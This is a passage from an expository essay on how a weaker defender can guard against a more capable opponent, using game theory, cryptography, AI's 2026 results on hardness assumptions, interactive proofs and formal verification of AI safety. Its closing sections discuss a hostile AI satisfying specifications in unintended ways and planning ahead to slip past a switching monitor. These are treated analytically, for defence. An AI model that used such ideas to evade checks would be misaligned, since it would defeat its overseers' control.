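where *m* is the rate at which she finds flaws, *μ* is the rate at which she repairs them after a break-in, *v* is what access is worth to him per unit of time, *r* is how productive his search is, and *c* is what each unit of effort costs him. If he does search, his chance of getting in first is 1 − √(*mμc*/*vr*).

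Suppose *m* and *μ* are both 3, *v* is 9, and *r* and *c* are both 1. The two sides of the condition are then equal, so he doesn't search. If better AI makes his search four times as productive, he will search and succeed half the time. To deter him again, she would have to quadruple *m* × *μ*, by doubling both rates or quadrupling either one, and that may cost more than the break-ins would. She also needs to know *v*, *r* and *c* to do the calculation, and an attacker's productivity with a new AI system may be the hardest of these to estimate.

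Majumdar and Chavan also prove that a defender will eventually close every hole in a finite list if she always has some chance of finding each one, her repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. If the list keeps growing, for example because the system accepts longer conversations or gets new tools, she will still eventually close each hole, but there may never be a time when all of them are closed.

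## What can be guaranteed without predicting the opponent

A defender who models an opponent's decision has to estimate what he wants and believes, and a capable opponent can mislead her. She can instead look for a choice that works tolerably well whatever he does. Mathematicians have proved how much such choices can guarantee in several kinds of contest. They have also proved that no method of prediction works against every opponent.

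### Why every predictor can be beaten

Suppose a customs service has a program that predicts from a smuggler's past trips whether he will take the north road or the south road each night. If the smuggler gets a copy, he can make the program wrong every night by running it first and taking the other road. An improved version will do no better if he gets a copy of that too.

This is a diagonal argument, named after a proof in which the mathematician Georg Cantor took a list of infinite decimals and constructed a number that differs from every number on it. Write 1 for the north road and 0 for the south road, and let *p*(*x*₁…*x*ₙ) be the prediction after *n* nights. The smuggler's next choice is

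*x*ₙ₊₁ = 1 − *p*(*x*₁…*x*ₙ)

Legg (2006) shows in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to reverse each answer. The sequence is therefore hardly more complex than the predictor it defeats. Making some choices at random doesn't help the predictor, because the smuggler can estimate which road it is more likely to name and take the other. The predictor will then be right no more than about half the time.

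Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and measures predictors in the same way. A predictor has learned a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*. This is because the predictor never learns the sequence in which each term is the opposite of what it predicts, so that sequence must have a complexity above *n*. But the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity can't be much below *n*.

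A simple predictor can still succeed against one particular complicated opponent. For example, a program that always answers "north" will eventually be right every time about a smuggler who makes a million erratic trips and then takes the north road for the rest of his life. The theorem rules out only a simple predictor that can learn to predict every opponent up to a high level of complexity. Legg also proved that beyond some level of complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that a given predictor can do this, even though such predictors exist.

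The theorem allows the predictor unlimited time and data. A simple predictor can then try all the short programs and learn any sequence that a reasonably fast program generates, so only sequences that are slow to generate defeat it. A smuggler who has to decide by nightfall could not beat it. But a real customs service also has to decide by nightfall, and a smuggler who has run its prediction program needs almost no extra time to do the opposite of what it predicts.

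A weaker defender can't use the same trick to make herself unpredictable. She would have to run her opponent's prediction program and then do the opposite of what it predicted. She has neither the program nor the computing power to run it, so she needs a way to be unpredictable that doesn't depend on knowing what he expects.

### Machines with limited memory

Game theorists have studied contests between two players with limited memory. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. The players are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next.

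Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that a sufficiently larger machine can exploit a smaller one completely. It identifies the smaller machine from its moves, then makes the best reply to every later move. But if the smaller machine has *n* states and the larger has *n*⁵, the larger machine's advantage shrinks to nothing as *n* grows. The player with the smaller machine can protect himself by choosing it at random before the game, for example by drawing a machine that repeats a random sequence of heads and tails. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, showed that in matching pennies, a machine needs about 2^*k* states to predict nearly every move of a machine with *k* states, or about 10^30 states if *k* is 100.

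This makes the smaller machine look much safer than it is. A computer with 100 bits of memory can be in 2^100 states, and it can store the first 100 moves of a repeating sequence and then predict the rest. Fortnow and Whang proved in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* that an efficient program can learn to beat every finite automaton that doesn't use chance, within a number of rounds that grows only moderately with the automaton's size. A defender who memorises a random patrol schedule and repeats it every few months is therefore safe only from opponents who don't record the patrols.

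### When being limited helps

*Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) proves that in a zero-sum game, a player with unlimited abilities can hold a finite automaton to the payoff it would get if its opponent always knew its next move. In some other games, however, the paper finds that the weaker player can "blackmail" the stronger one.

Suppose two players each get 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The weaker player is a machine that cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones, as long as the stronger player cooperates. If the stronger player defects, the machine defects for the next ten rounds and then starts again.

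The stronger player averages 1.5 points if he puts up with this. If he defects, he can do no better than 4 points in one round and 1 in each of the next ten, an average of about 1.3. So he cooperates, and the machine averages 3.5, which is more than the 3 it would get if both sides always cooperated. He may understand that the arrangement is unfair, but he can't bargain with a machine that can't change its behaviour.

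The machine's limitation works as a commitment only if the stronger player finds out how the machine behaves, which isn't always easy. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine with *n* states that cooperates only after its opponent has made a particular sequence of *n* − 1 moves. If the machine has 21 states, the other player may not find the sequence in the first million rounds. The limitation also has to be real. If a person announces that she will never back down, a capable opponent can test whether she means it.

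More computing power can seem to be a disadvantage, as in a puzzle discussed in *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to turn down another $1,000. A player who can simulate the predictor already knows what is in the box, so she seems to have no reason to turn down the $1,000. The predictor expects her to take it and leaves the box empty. A player who can't simulate the predictor has a better chance of getting the million.

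A defender can use commitment against a more capable opponent only if the opponent has something to gain by going along with it. It works for a small country that can make an invasion do the invader more harm than good, but not against an opponent whose only aim is to harm the defender.

### Random choices that nobody can exploit

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game with no safe fixed move, because each move loses to another. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If the defender plays each move with probability 1/3, then whatever her opponent does, she can expect

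1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × (−1) = 0

Like the guard who tosses a coin to choose a gate, she doesn't need to know anything about her opponent, however clever he is.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options has a strategy of this kind. Let *a*(*i*, *j*) be the defender's gain when she plays *i* and her opponent plays *j*, and let *p* and *q* be the probabilities with which they choose their moves. Then

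max over *p* of min over *j* of Σᵢ *p*(*i*) *a*(*i*, *j*) = min over *q* of max over *i* of Σⱼ *q*(*j*) *a*(*i*, *j*)

The left side is the most she can guarantee if he knows her probabilities. The right side is the least he can hold her to if she knows his. Since the two sides are equal, neither player loses anything when the other learns the probabilities. A *p* that achieves the left side is her minimax strategy, which minimizes her worst-case expected loss.

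The right probabilities are not always equal. If a win with rock counts double, the minimax strategy is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Making rock more valuable leads a careful player to use paper more often, rather than rock, because her opponent is now more tempted by rock.

The opponent may know the probabilities, but he must not learn the result of the defender's draw before he moves. If he does, he can beat her every time, and her guarantee falls from 0 to −1. He might watch her roll the dice or get hold of the program that generates her random numbers. People who make up "random" sequences in their heads also tend to avoid repeating themselves, which gives him a pattern to exploit. A defender who relies on a random schedule therefore has to protect the dice and the schedule as carefully as what she is guarding.

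Against a beginner who always plays rock, the minimax strategy still only breaks even on average, while a player who predicted his moves could win every round. The strategy is therefore most attractive to a player whose opponent reasons better than she does, because she would probably gain little by trying to outguess him.

### Doing nearly as well as the best fixed choice

A defender who doesn't know the payoffs in advance can't calculate a minimax strategy, but she can learn from repeated contests. Suppose a bank has 10 fraud filters and can run one each day. Each evening it finds out how much it would have lost that day with each filter, on a scale from 0 to 1.

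One method gives every filter a starting weight of 1. Each evening the bank multiplies each filter's weight by e^(−*η* × loss), where *η* is a small number, and the next morning it picks a filter at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If *η* is 0.043, a filter loses about 4% of its weight after the worst possible day. A filter that has had 100 more such days than another has about 1.4% of the other's weight, so the bank will rarely use it.

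Regret is how much worse a sequence of choices did than the best single fixed choice in hindsight. With *N* options and *T* rounds, and the best choice of *η*, this method has an expected regret of at most

√(*T* ln *N* / 2)

For 10 filters and 10,000 days, this is about 107, or 1.1% of the days. The bank can expect to lose at most 107 more than if it had chosen the best filter on the first day and kept it. This holds even if the fraudsters know the method, as long as they can't see which filter the bank has drawn for the day.

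The method needs many rounds. The limit is 10.7 for 100 days, or nearly 11% of the rounds. For a single day it is 1.07, which is more than the bank could lose, so the guarantee is useless. The method suits a bank that faces small frauds every day much better than a government that can't risk a single loss.

The guarantee also means less when the opponent reacts to the defender's past choices. In the game where mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection earns 1, an opponent might cooperate in the first round and then copy the defender's previous move. If she defects in all 10,000 rounds, she gets 4 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 10,003. Her regret is zero, because the opponent defected in every round but the first, and cooperating against those same moves would have earned her almost nothing. But if she had always cooperated, the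 opponent would have cooperated too, and she would have earned 30,000 points.

Regret is calculated as if the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the defender did. But a burglar would not have kept trying the back door if she had locked it from the start. Low regret therefore shows that she responded well to the attacks she faced, but not whether a different defence would have led to better or worse ones.

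### Calibrated forecasts without understanding

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. An opponent who hears the forecast first can prevent this by attacking whenever she gives an attack a chance below 50% and staying at home otherwise. All her forecasts below 50% are then too low, and the rest are too high. Legg notes that the statistician Philip Dawid showed in 1985 that every forecasting system is badly calibrated for some sequence of events.

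In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can avoid this by randomising. The opponent may know her method and all her past forecasts, but he has to decide what to do before she draws today's forecast.

One way to do this is to forecast in whole percentages and keep a record for each. Suppose attacks have happened more than 40% of the time when she said 40%, and less than 41% of the time when she said 41%. She draws at random between those two forecasts. If the opponent attacks, her record gets worse at 40% but better at 41%. If he doesn't attack, the reverse happens. With the right odds, neither choice lets him push her record steadily away from calibration. Unless one of her forecasts already has a perfect record, she can find two neighbouring percentages like this, because attacks can't happen less than 0% or more than 100% of the time.

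The method requires no knowledge of the opponent, so good calibration is weak evidence that a forecaster understands him. If he attacks every second night, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance every night is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who correctly alternates between 100% and 0% is also perfectly calibrated, but only the second can tell the guards which nights to stay awake. Anyone judging a forecaster should therefore also check how well she distinguishes nights with attacks from nights without them.

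### The worst case over an uncertainty set

Brown and Cox advise choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss over an uncertainty set, which contains all the probability assignments consistent with what the defender knows. This is an example of robust optimisation.

For their attacker with two plans, they give the probabilities of attack in three cases, and these determine the expected number of deaths under each defence:

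| Defence | He can research neither plan | He can research only B | He can research both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Only B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Both, lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

For example, if she defends only B and he can research both plans, he uses A whenever it would work (probability 0.3) and B when only B would work (probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42). The expected deaths are 0.3 × 1,000,000 + 0.42 × 100,000 = 342,000.

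Defending both lightly has by far the best worst case. The defender can't improve on it by choosing among the three defences at random, because each of them has at least 144,000 expected deaths if the attacker can research both plans. She also doesn't need to know how likely the three cases are, because the light defence leads to at most 144,000 expected deaths in each of them.

If the attacker probably can't do any research, defending only B is better than this cautious approach, and a defender with good evidence of this should defend only B. Robust optimisation is for a defender who has no such evidence, or who suspects that the opponent planted it.

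The answer also depends on which cases she includes in the set. Brown and Cox leave out an attacker who can research only A. The omission is harmless in this example because the expected deaths are the same as when he can research both, but she could know that only by working it out. If she includes every possibility she can imagine, however far-fetched, she may end up spending everything on the worst one.

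### An opponent who predicts everything

*Diagonalization* (Habryka, 2025) describes an opponent who can easily predict everything the defender will do, including how she will respond to his attempts to predict her. He can treat her like any other part of his surroundings, working out how she would react to each of his possible actions and picking the one that leads to the result he wants. If she tries to outguess him, he has already allowed for her guess. This is the smuggler's trick with the roles reversed, because the stronger side now has a copy of the weaker side's program.

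Two players can't both predict and beat each other's move at rock-paper-scissors. If one player foresees that the other will play rock, he plays paper. If she foresees the paper, she plays scissors, so his prediction of rock was wrong. Two agents can predict each other perfectly as long as neither tries to do the opposite of what the other expects. For example, two drivers can each correctly expect the other to keep to the right. The first version of Habryka's argument concluded that perfect mutual prediction was never possible, and Habryka corrected the proof after a reader pointed out the exception.

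Habryka advises falling back on a minimax strategy against an opponent who predicts everything. The guarantee this provides depends on whether the opponent can predict even the defender's random choices. If not, she still breaks even on average at rock-paper-scissors. Otherwise she loses every round, and in any game she can do no better than choose the fixed move whose worst outcome is least bad.

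To manipulate a defender by predicting her, a real opponent has to build a model of her from information about her, run the model, and search for something it can show her that will make her do what it wants. Habryka suggests a countermeasure for each of these tasks.

The defender can limit what hostile people learn about her by removing them from her surroundings. In 1947, for example, President Truman ordered loyalty checks on all civilian employees of the US government. There were real Soviet spies to find, but such purges also catch many innocent people, as *Paranoia* acknowledges.

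She can also behave erratically, which forces an opponent to run his model many more times. Richard Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he was so angry about communism that he might use nuclear weapons, but the war continued for years.

Finally, she can ignore sources of information that an opponent could control, which makes it harder for him to find an input that manipulates her. Governments do something similar when they accept only official figures. This protects them from people who adjust the numbers to suit themselves, but it can also exclude accurate information. During the Vietnam War, the CIA analyst Samuel Adams found evidence of about 600,000 enemy fighters. One of the agency's directorates refused to use even a lower figure of 500,000 because it wasn't official, and an official conference settled on 299,000.

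A reader commenting on *Diagonalization* counts five strategies instead of three. The reader separates keeping one's own information private from taking away an opponent's power over things that matter, such as a joint bank account, and adds retaliation, which describes Nixon's threat better than unpredictability does. Habryka acknowledges that the model leaves out other useful measures, such as hiring independent auditors, because it includes only two agents.

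The same reader's more important objection is that erratic behaviour can backfire. If an opponent can predict the defender completely, her strange action may be exactly what he wanted. Hackers often succeed by getting a computer into an unusual state that its designers never tested, and con artists by persuading an employee to make an exception to the rules. The reader recommends that the defender have a small set of permitted actions and a fixed procedure, because an opponent can only make her do things she is sometimes willing to do. Habryka agreed that erratic behaviour backfires in this case.

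This is compatible with the advice to randomise, because the two deal with different dangers. A clerk who pays invoices should follow the same procedure every time, because someone may try to talk her into an unusual payment. A guard should vary his rounds so that no one can predict where he will be. He can do this and still follow a fixed procedure if he draws each night's route at random from a short list of tested routes and keeps to it whatever anyone tells him. Erratic behaviour is different because the guard chooses it on the spot, often in response to something the opponent has done.

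### Missing moves and poor guarantees

All these guarantees assume that the list of possible moves is complete. Choosing moves with fair dice protects a rock-paper-scissors player from being outguessed, but not from an opponent who bribes the referee. The bank's regret is low only relative to its 10 filters, all of which may miss a new kind of fraud. In Brown and Cox's example, suppose the attacker has a third plan, which would kill a million people if it succeeded and has an 80% chance of success whichever of the three defences is used. If he can't research his plans, he will choose this one, and expected deaths will be 800,000 instead of at most 144,000. A cognitively uncontainable opponent has, by definition, plans that are not on the defender's list.

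Even with a complete list, the best guarantee may be very weak. A guard who can watch only one of 100 equally valuable gates should choose it at random each night. He will stop 1% of attempts, and no other schedule will stop more against a thief who also chooses at random. If the owner bricks up 98 of the gates, the guard will stop half of attempts by choosing at random between the remaining two.

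## Using checks that are easier than the attack

A defender can keep out a stronger attacker when defending takes less work than attacking, as when an owner bricks up a gate that a thief would have to break through. Similarly, checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines an employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and three billion users form more than 10^2,200 such groups. But if a stranger gives her a list of 300 names, she can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs. The check works even if the stranger is far cleverer than she is and wants to deceive her.

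A defender can design a system so that an attacker has to solve a hard problem to break it, which is how most encryption works. She can also let a stronger system solve a hard problem for her and accept only answers she can check, as mathematicians do with proofs.

### Encryption that no amount of skill can break

The one-time pad is a cipher whose key is random, as long as the message, and used only once. Suppose the message is 101 and the key is 011. The sender compares them bit by bit and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, which gives 110. The receiver does the same with 110 and the key, and gets 101 back.

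An eavesdropper who sees 110 can try all eight keys:

| Key | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 110 | 111 | 100 | 101 | 010 | 011 | 000 | 001 |

Every possible message appears exactly once in the table, and the keys are equally likely, so an attacker who thought beforehand that there was a 60% chance of the message being 101 still thinks so. A faster computer would only produce the same table sooner. This is called information-theoretic security, and it holds however much computing power or skill the attacker has.

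Claude Shannon proved in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that perfect secrecy needs a key with at least as many possible values as the message, so two embassies that want to exchange a gigabyte must first deliver a gigabyte of key by some safe route. Using a key twice breaks the secrecy. If the sender encrypts 101 and 001 with the same key, 011, the results are 110 and 010. An eavesdropper who compares the results learns that the two messages differ only in their first bit. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read parts of nearly 3,000 messages.

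The pad also doesn't protect against tampering. If the first bit means "attack" or "wait", an enemy can reverse the order by flipping that bit in transit, without learning what the order was. A spy who photographs the key can read every message encrypted with it.

### Encryption that depends on a hard calculation

Most encryption offers only computational security, which holds if the attacker cannot carry out a certain calculation in practice. RSA, a system in use since the 1970s, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is quicker than starting from 3,233 and finding 61 and 53. A common RSA key contains the product of two prime numbers, each about 300 digits long. The owner publishes the product so that people can send her secret messages without first getting a secret key from her. She keeps the primes secret and uses them to read the messages.

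A defender can fairly easily allow for an attacker whose only advantage is speed. An ordinary cipher with a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible keys, and an attacker who tries a billion billion of them per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A computer a billion times faster would need about 10,000 years. Adding 30 bits to the key would cancel that improvement, with almost no extra work for the defender.

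An attacker with a better idea is much harder to plan for. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People believe it is because skilled mathematicians have tried for decades to find a fast method and failed, but that is evidence about what those mathematicians can do, and a more capable attacker might succeed.

HAWK was a newer proposed method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or a software update. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that in 2026, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics in about 60 hours of work. For the smallest test version, the resulting attack cut the work of finding a key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it from consideration as a US standard. Nobody had been relying on it, and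 Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack still takes exponential time, so longer keys would make it harder.

### What AI did to hardness assumptions in autumn 2026

Computer scientists often assume that a well-studied problem is hard and then prove that other problems must be hard too. AI refuted several of these assumptions in October 2026.

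The best-known conjecture concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for each of three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to determine whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying all the settings takes 2^*n* steps, so each extra switch doubles the work. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero.

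OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic then released its own. Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out constants and smaller factors, OpenAI's algorithm takes

2^(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)) steps

The multiplier of *n* in the exponent falls towards zero as *n* grows. The hypothesis had ruled this out, so it is false, and so is a stronger version of it. But the multiplier falls extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the missing constant set to 1, it is still about 0.97 for a million switches and 0.66 for 2^100 of them.

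The real algorithm is even less useful to a codebreaker. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the switches and rules). The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs people already use for such puzzles. It also doesn't speed up every problem of this kind, because translating some of them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The refutation therefore doesn't weaken any encryption in use. It removes the support for many proofs that other problems are hard, though Fortnow notes that those problems may be hard anyway.

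The 3SUM hypothesis concerned the much easier problem of deciding whether any three of *n* whole numbers add up to zero. MIT's *6.890 Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (2014) taught the conjecture that this takes roughly *n*² steps. A similar conjecture held that finding the shortest route between every pair of *n* points in a network takes roughly *n*³ steps. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), simplifying and strengthening a proof by an internal Anthropic model. The exponents fall from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a billion numbers, the first change reduces the steps by about 1.6%, ignoring constants. That reduction doesn't affect encryption in use, which relies on problems that an attacker can't solve in the time available.

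P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, matters far more. If the answer were yes, and the method for solving them were fast in practice, attackers could break almost all encryption except the one-time pad. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he believes the answer is no and doesn't expect to live to see a proof. Even a proof that the answer is no would not show that today's ciphers are safe, because it would establish only that some cases of some problems are hard, and a cipher needs almost every key to be hard to find.

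### Attacks on RSA itself

Google DeepMind's agents attacked something closer to the encryption people use. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found more efficient ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a forgery still takes four billion requests. At a thousand requests per second, that would take 46 days. Keys of this length were already obsolete, but some old equipment still uses them, and its owners now have a stronger reason to replace it. Kovacs reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

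Doubling the length of an RSA key makes it far more than twice as hard to break. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how Stephen Weis used Claude in September to adapt existing software and factor an 896-bit number in ten days, using about 30 years of graphics processor time. By the usual rough formula for the best known factoring method, a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as that number and a 2048-bit key takes tens of billions of times as much, so only a better method would make the 2048-bit key practical to break.

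By late November there were rumours that an AI company had found a cryptographic vulnerability. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining a claim that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency responsible for codes, and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but they did not consider this an "immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, notes that the NSA didn't name the systems affected. The experts Geller (2026) interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

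The NSA told operators of national security systems to hurry their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. This surprised the security expert Bruce Schneier, because the methods are all relatively new (Schneier (2026), *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). HAWK was also a post-quantum scheme. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* adds that most post-quantum methods rely on a few mathematical ideas, so one discovery might break several of them.

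A defender can combine an old cryptographic method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. She also has to consider how long her messages must stay secret, because an opponent can record encrypted messages today and read them after finding a better method. Medical records that must stay private for 20 years need encryption that will withstand the attackers of 2046. Signatures carry less of this risk, because a defender who hears of a new attack in time can stop accepting signatures that it could forge.

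### Questioning a prover who knows everything

A list of 300 friends is easy to check because it fits on a page. Other answers have no such short proof. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier asks an all-powerful prover a series of random questions that a liar will almost certainly fail to answer consistently.

One such method, the sum-check protocol, tests a claim about a long addition. Take the formula

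*g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*xy* + *y*

With *x* and *y* each set to 0 or 1, its four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, which add up to 9. The verifier could add these herself, but a formula with 50 variables would have about a million billion values. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, here 101. The first round goes like this:

1. The prover claims that the total is 9.
2. He adds up the two cases for *y* and sends the formula that remains, *s*(*x*) = *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1) = 7*x* + 1.
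3. The verifier checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
4. She draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 40, and calculates *s*(40) = 281, which leaves a remainder of 79.
5. The prover now has to show that *g*(40, 0) + *g*(40, 1) is 79, a claim of the same kind with one variable fewer.

After the last round no variables are left, and the verifier works out a single value of *g* herself.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the total is 10. The true formula, 7*x* + 1, would fail her check, so he sends something else, such as 8*x* + 1, which gives 1 + 9 = 10. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, and these two meet at *x* = 0, so unless she draws 0, he must defend another false claim. If she draws 40, for example, he has to show that the next sum is 18 modulo 101, when it is really 79. His chance of escaping in each round is at most 1 in 101. With 50 variables and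 a prime near 10^18, his overall chance of escaping is at most about 50 in 10^18.

His intelligence doesn't help him, because he has to send his formula before he knows the verifier's number. If he could predict that she would draw 40, he could send 30*x* + 91, which passes her first check and also gives 79 at *x* = 40. She therefore has to keep him from predicting her draws, like the guard who draws his route at random.

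Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the protocol, and Adi Shamir built on it in *IP = PSPACE* (1992) to prove that a verifier can check any answer a computer could reach with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take far too long to repeat. Such answers include who wins many board games with perfect play. A prover who had solved such a game could convince a beginner that the first player wins, even if she didn't understand the moves.

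The prover would have to solve the game first, which is impractical for something like chess. The verifier also needs a question she can state exactly, and nobody knows how to turn "this agent will not harm us" into a formula like *g*. Some researchers hope to relax that requirement by having AI systems debate each other in front of a weaker judge.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A reader can check a written proof without questioning the writer if every step is explicit. With a proof checker such as Lean, the writer puts the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The writer's confidence has no effect on this test, though it may lead a person reading an ordinary proof to accept a gap.

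Mathematicians now accept many AI-made proofs on this basis before anyone understands them. When OpenAI's model settled a question about quantum games that Henry Yuen had left open in 2016, Yuen presumed the proof was right, partly because it had a Lean version, and expected to need some time to understand it (Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*). Xu Yue (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that Impagliazzo found the first version of the proof refuting his hypothesis completely unreadable. A group of experts rewrote the proof before OpenAI published it, and they plan another version that people can follow throughout.

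A person can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student in 1985 verifying a difficult manuscript line by line. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it, but he had none.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean's ordinary arithmetic for counting numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, because there are no negative counting numbers. Suppose a company asks an AI system to prove that "budget minus spending" never falls below zero. If the program uses counting numbers, the theorem is true however much the system spends, so the proof doesn't show that spending stays within budget. Szeider checked OpenAI's refutation in this way and confirmed that the Lean statement expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker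 limit on the number of steps. A capable opponent could also look for a bug in the kernel, so a careful defender would run the proof through a second checker that other people wrote.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The new rules, described in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), limit each author to five submissions, make all submissions public under their authors' names, and require a video for each in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI. The public list still grew to 1,665 submissions, about twice the usual number.

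A video is only moderate evidence of understanding, since an author can read out an explanation that an AI wrote. In-person questions are harder to prepare for. A group of theorists whom Fortnow quotes in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) want universities to consider at most three of a job candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards and to test the candidate's understanding of them, for example through a blackboard talk.

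### Asking for a proof that an AI system is safe

The same gap might let people use an AI system they don't trust. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose hardware that runs a powerful AI's programs only if they come with a machine-checked proof that they meet stated requirements. The AI could write both the program and the proof, because the checker can be simple even if the AI is complex. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no agent, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible.

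*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it fails to. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme based on this approach.

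Engineers have already done something similar for ordinary software. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof took around 20 person-years and assumed that the processor works as described. It did not cover leaks of secrets through small differences in timing, which researchers revealed in many processors in 2018.

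Critics object that a proof covers only what someone thought to specify. Suppose a sorting program is required only to produce output in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The engineer can also require the output to contain the same items as the input, but the program could still send a copy of the list to a stranger. Many programs may satisfy even a good specification, and a hostile system can offer whichever one suits its purposes.

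Proofs are much harder to use for guarantees about the physical world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has models or measurements of people, bodies and societies good enough to turn it into a strong guarantee about them. Suppose a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way. The defender can then guarantee only that the chance of disaster is at most about 1%. A capable opponent makes the risk worse because it can look for the model's errors and exploit them.

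Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be cautious without being complete. It can include a range of possibilities, like the uncertainty sets that Brown and Cox recommend, and the proof then has to hold for all of them. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch control to a simpler system when the two differ. This works if the mismatch appears before the harm does, but an opponent that plans ahead may be able to keep the mismatch from appearing in time.

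Writing proofs, at least, is quickly getting easier. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language built for this purpose, and 27% in Lean. Fortnow wrote *Complexity and Lean* (2026) to explain why OpenAI's results on certain classes of computation had no Lean proofs. His explanation was that even an obvious fact about running time is very hard to formalise. OpenAI released a Lean proof of one of those results before he published the post.

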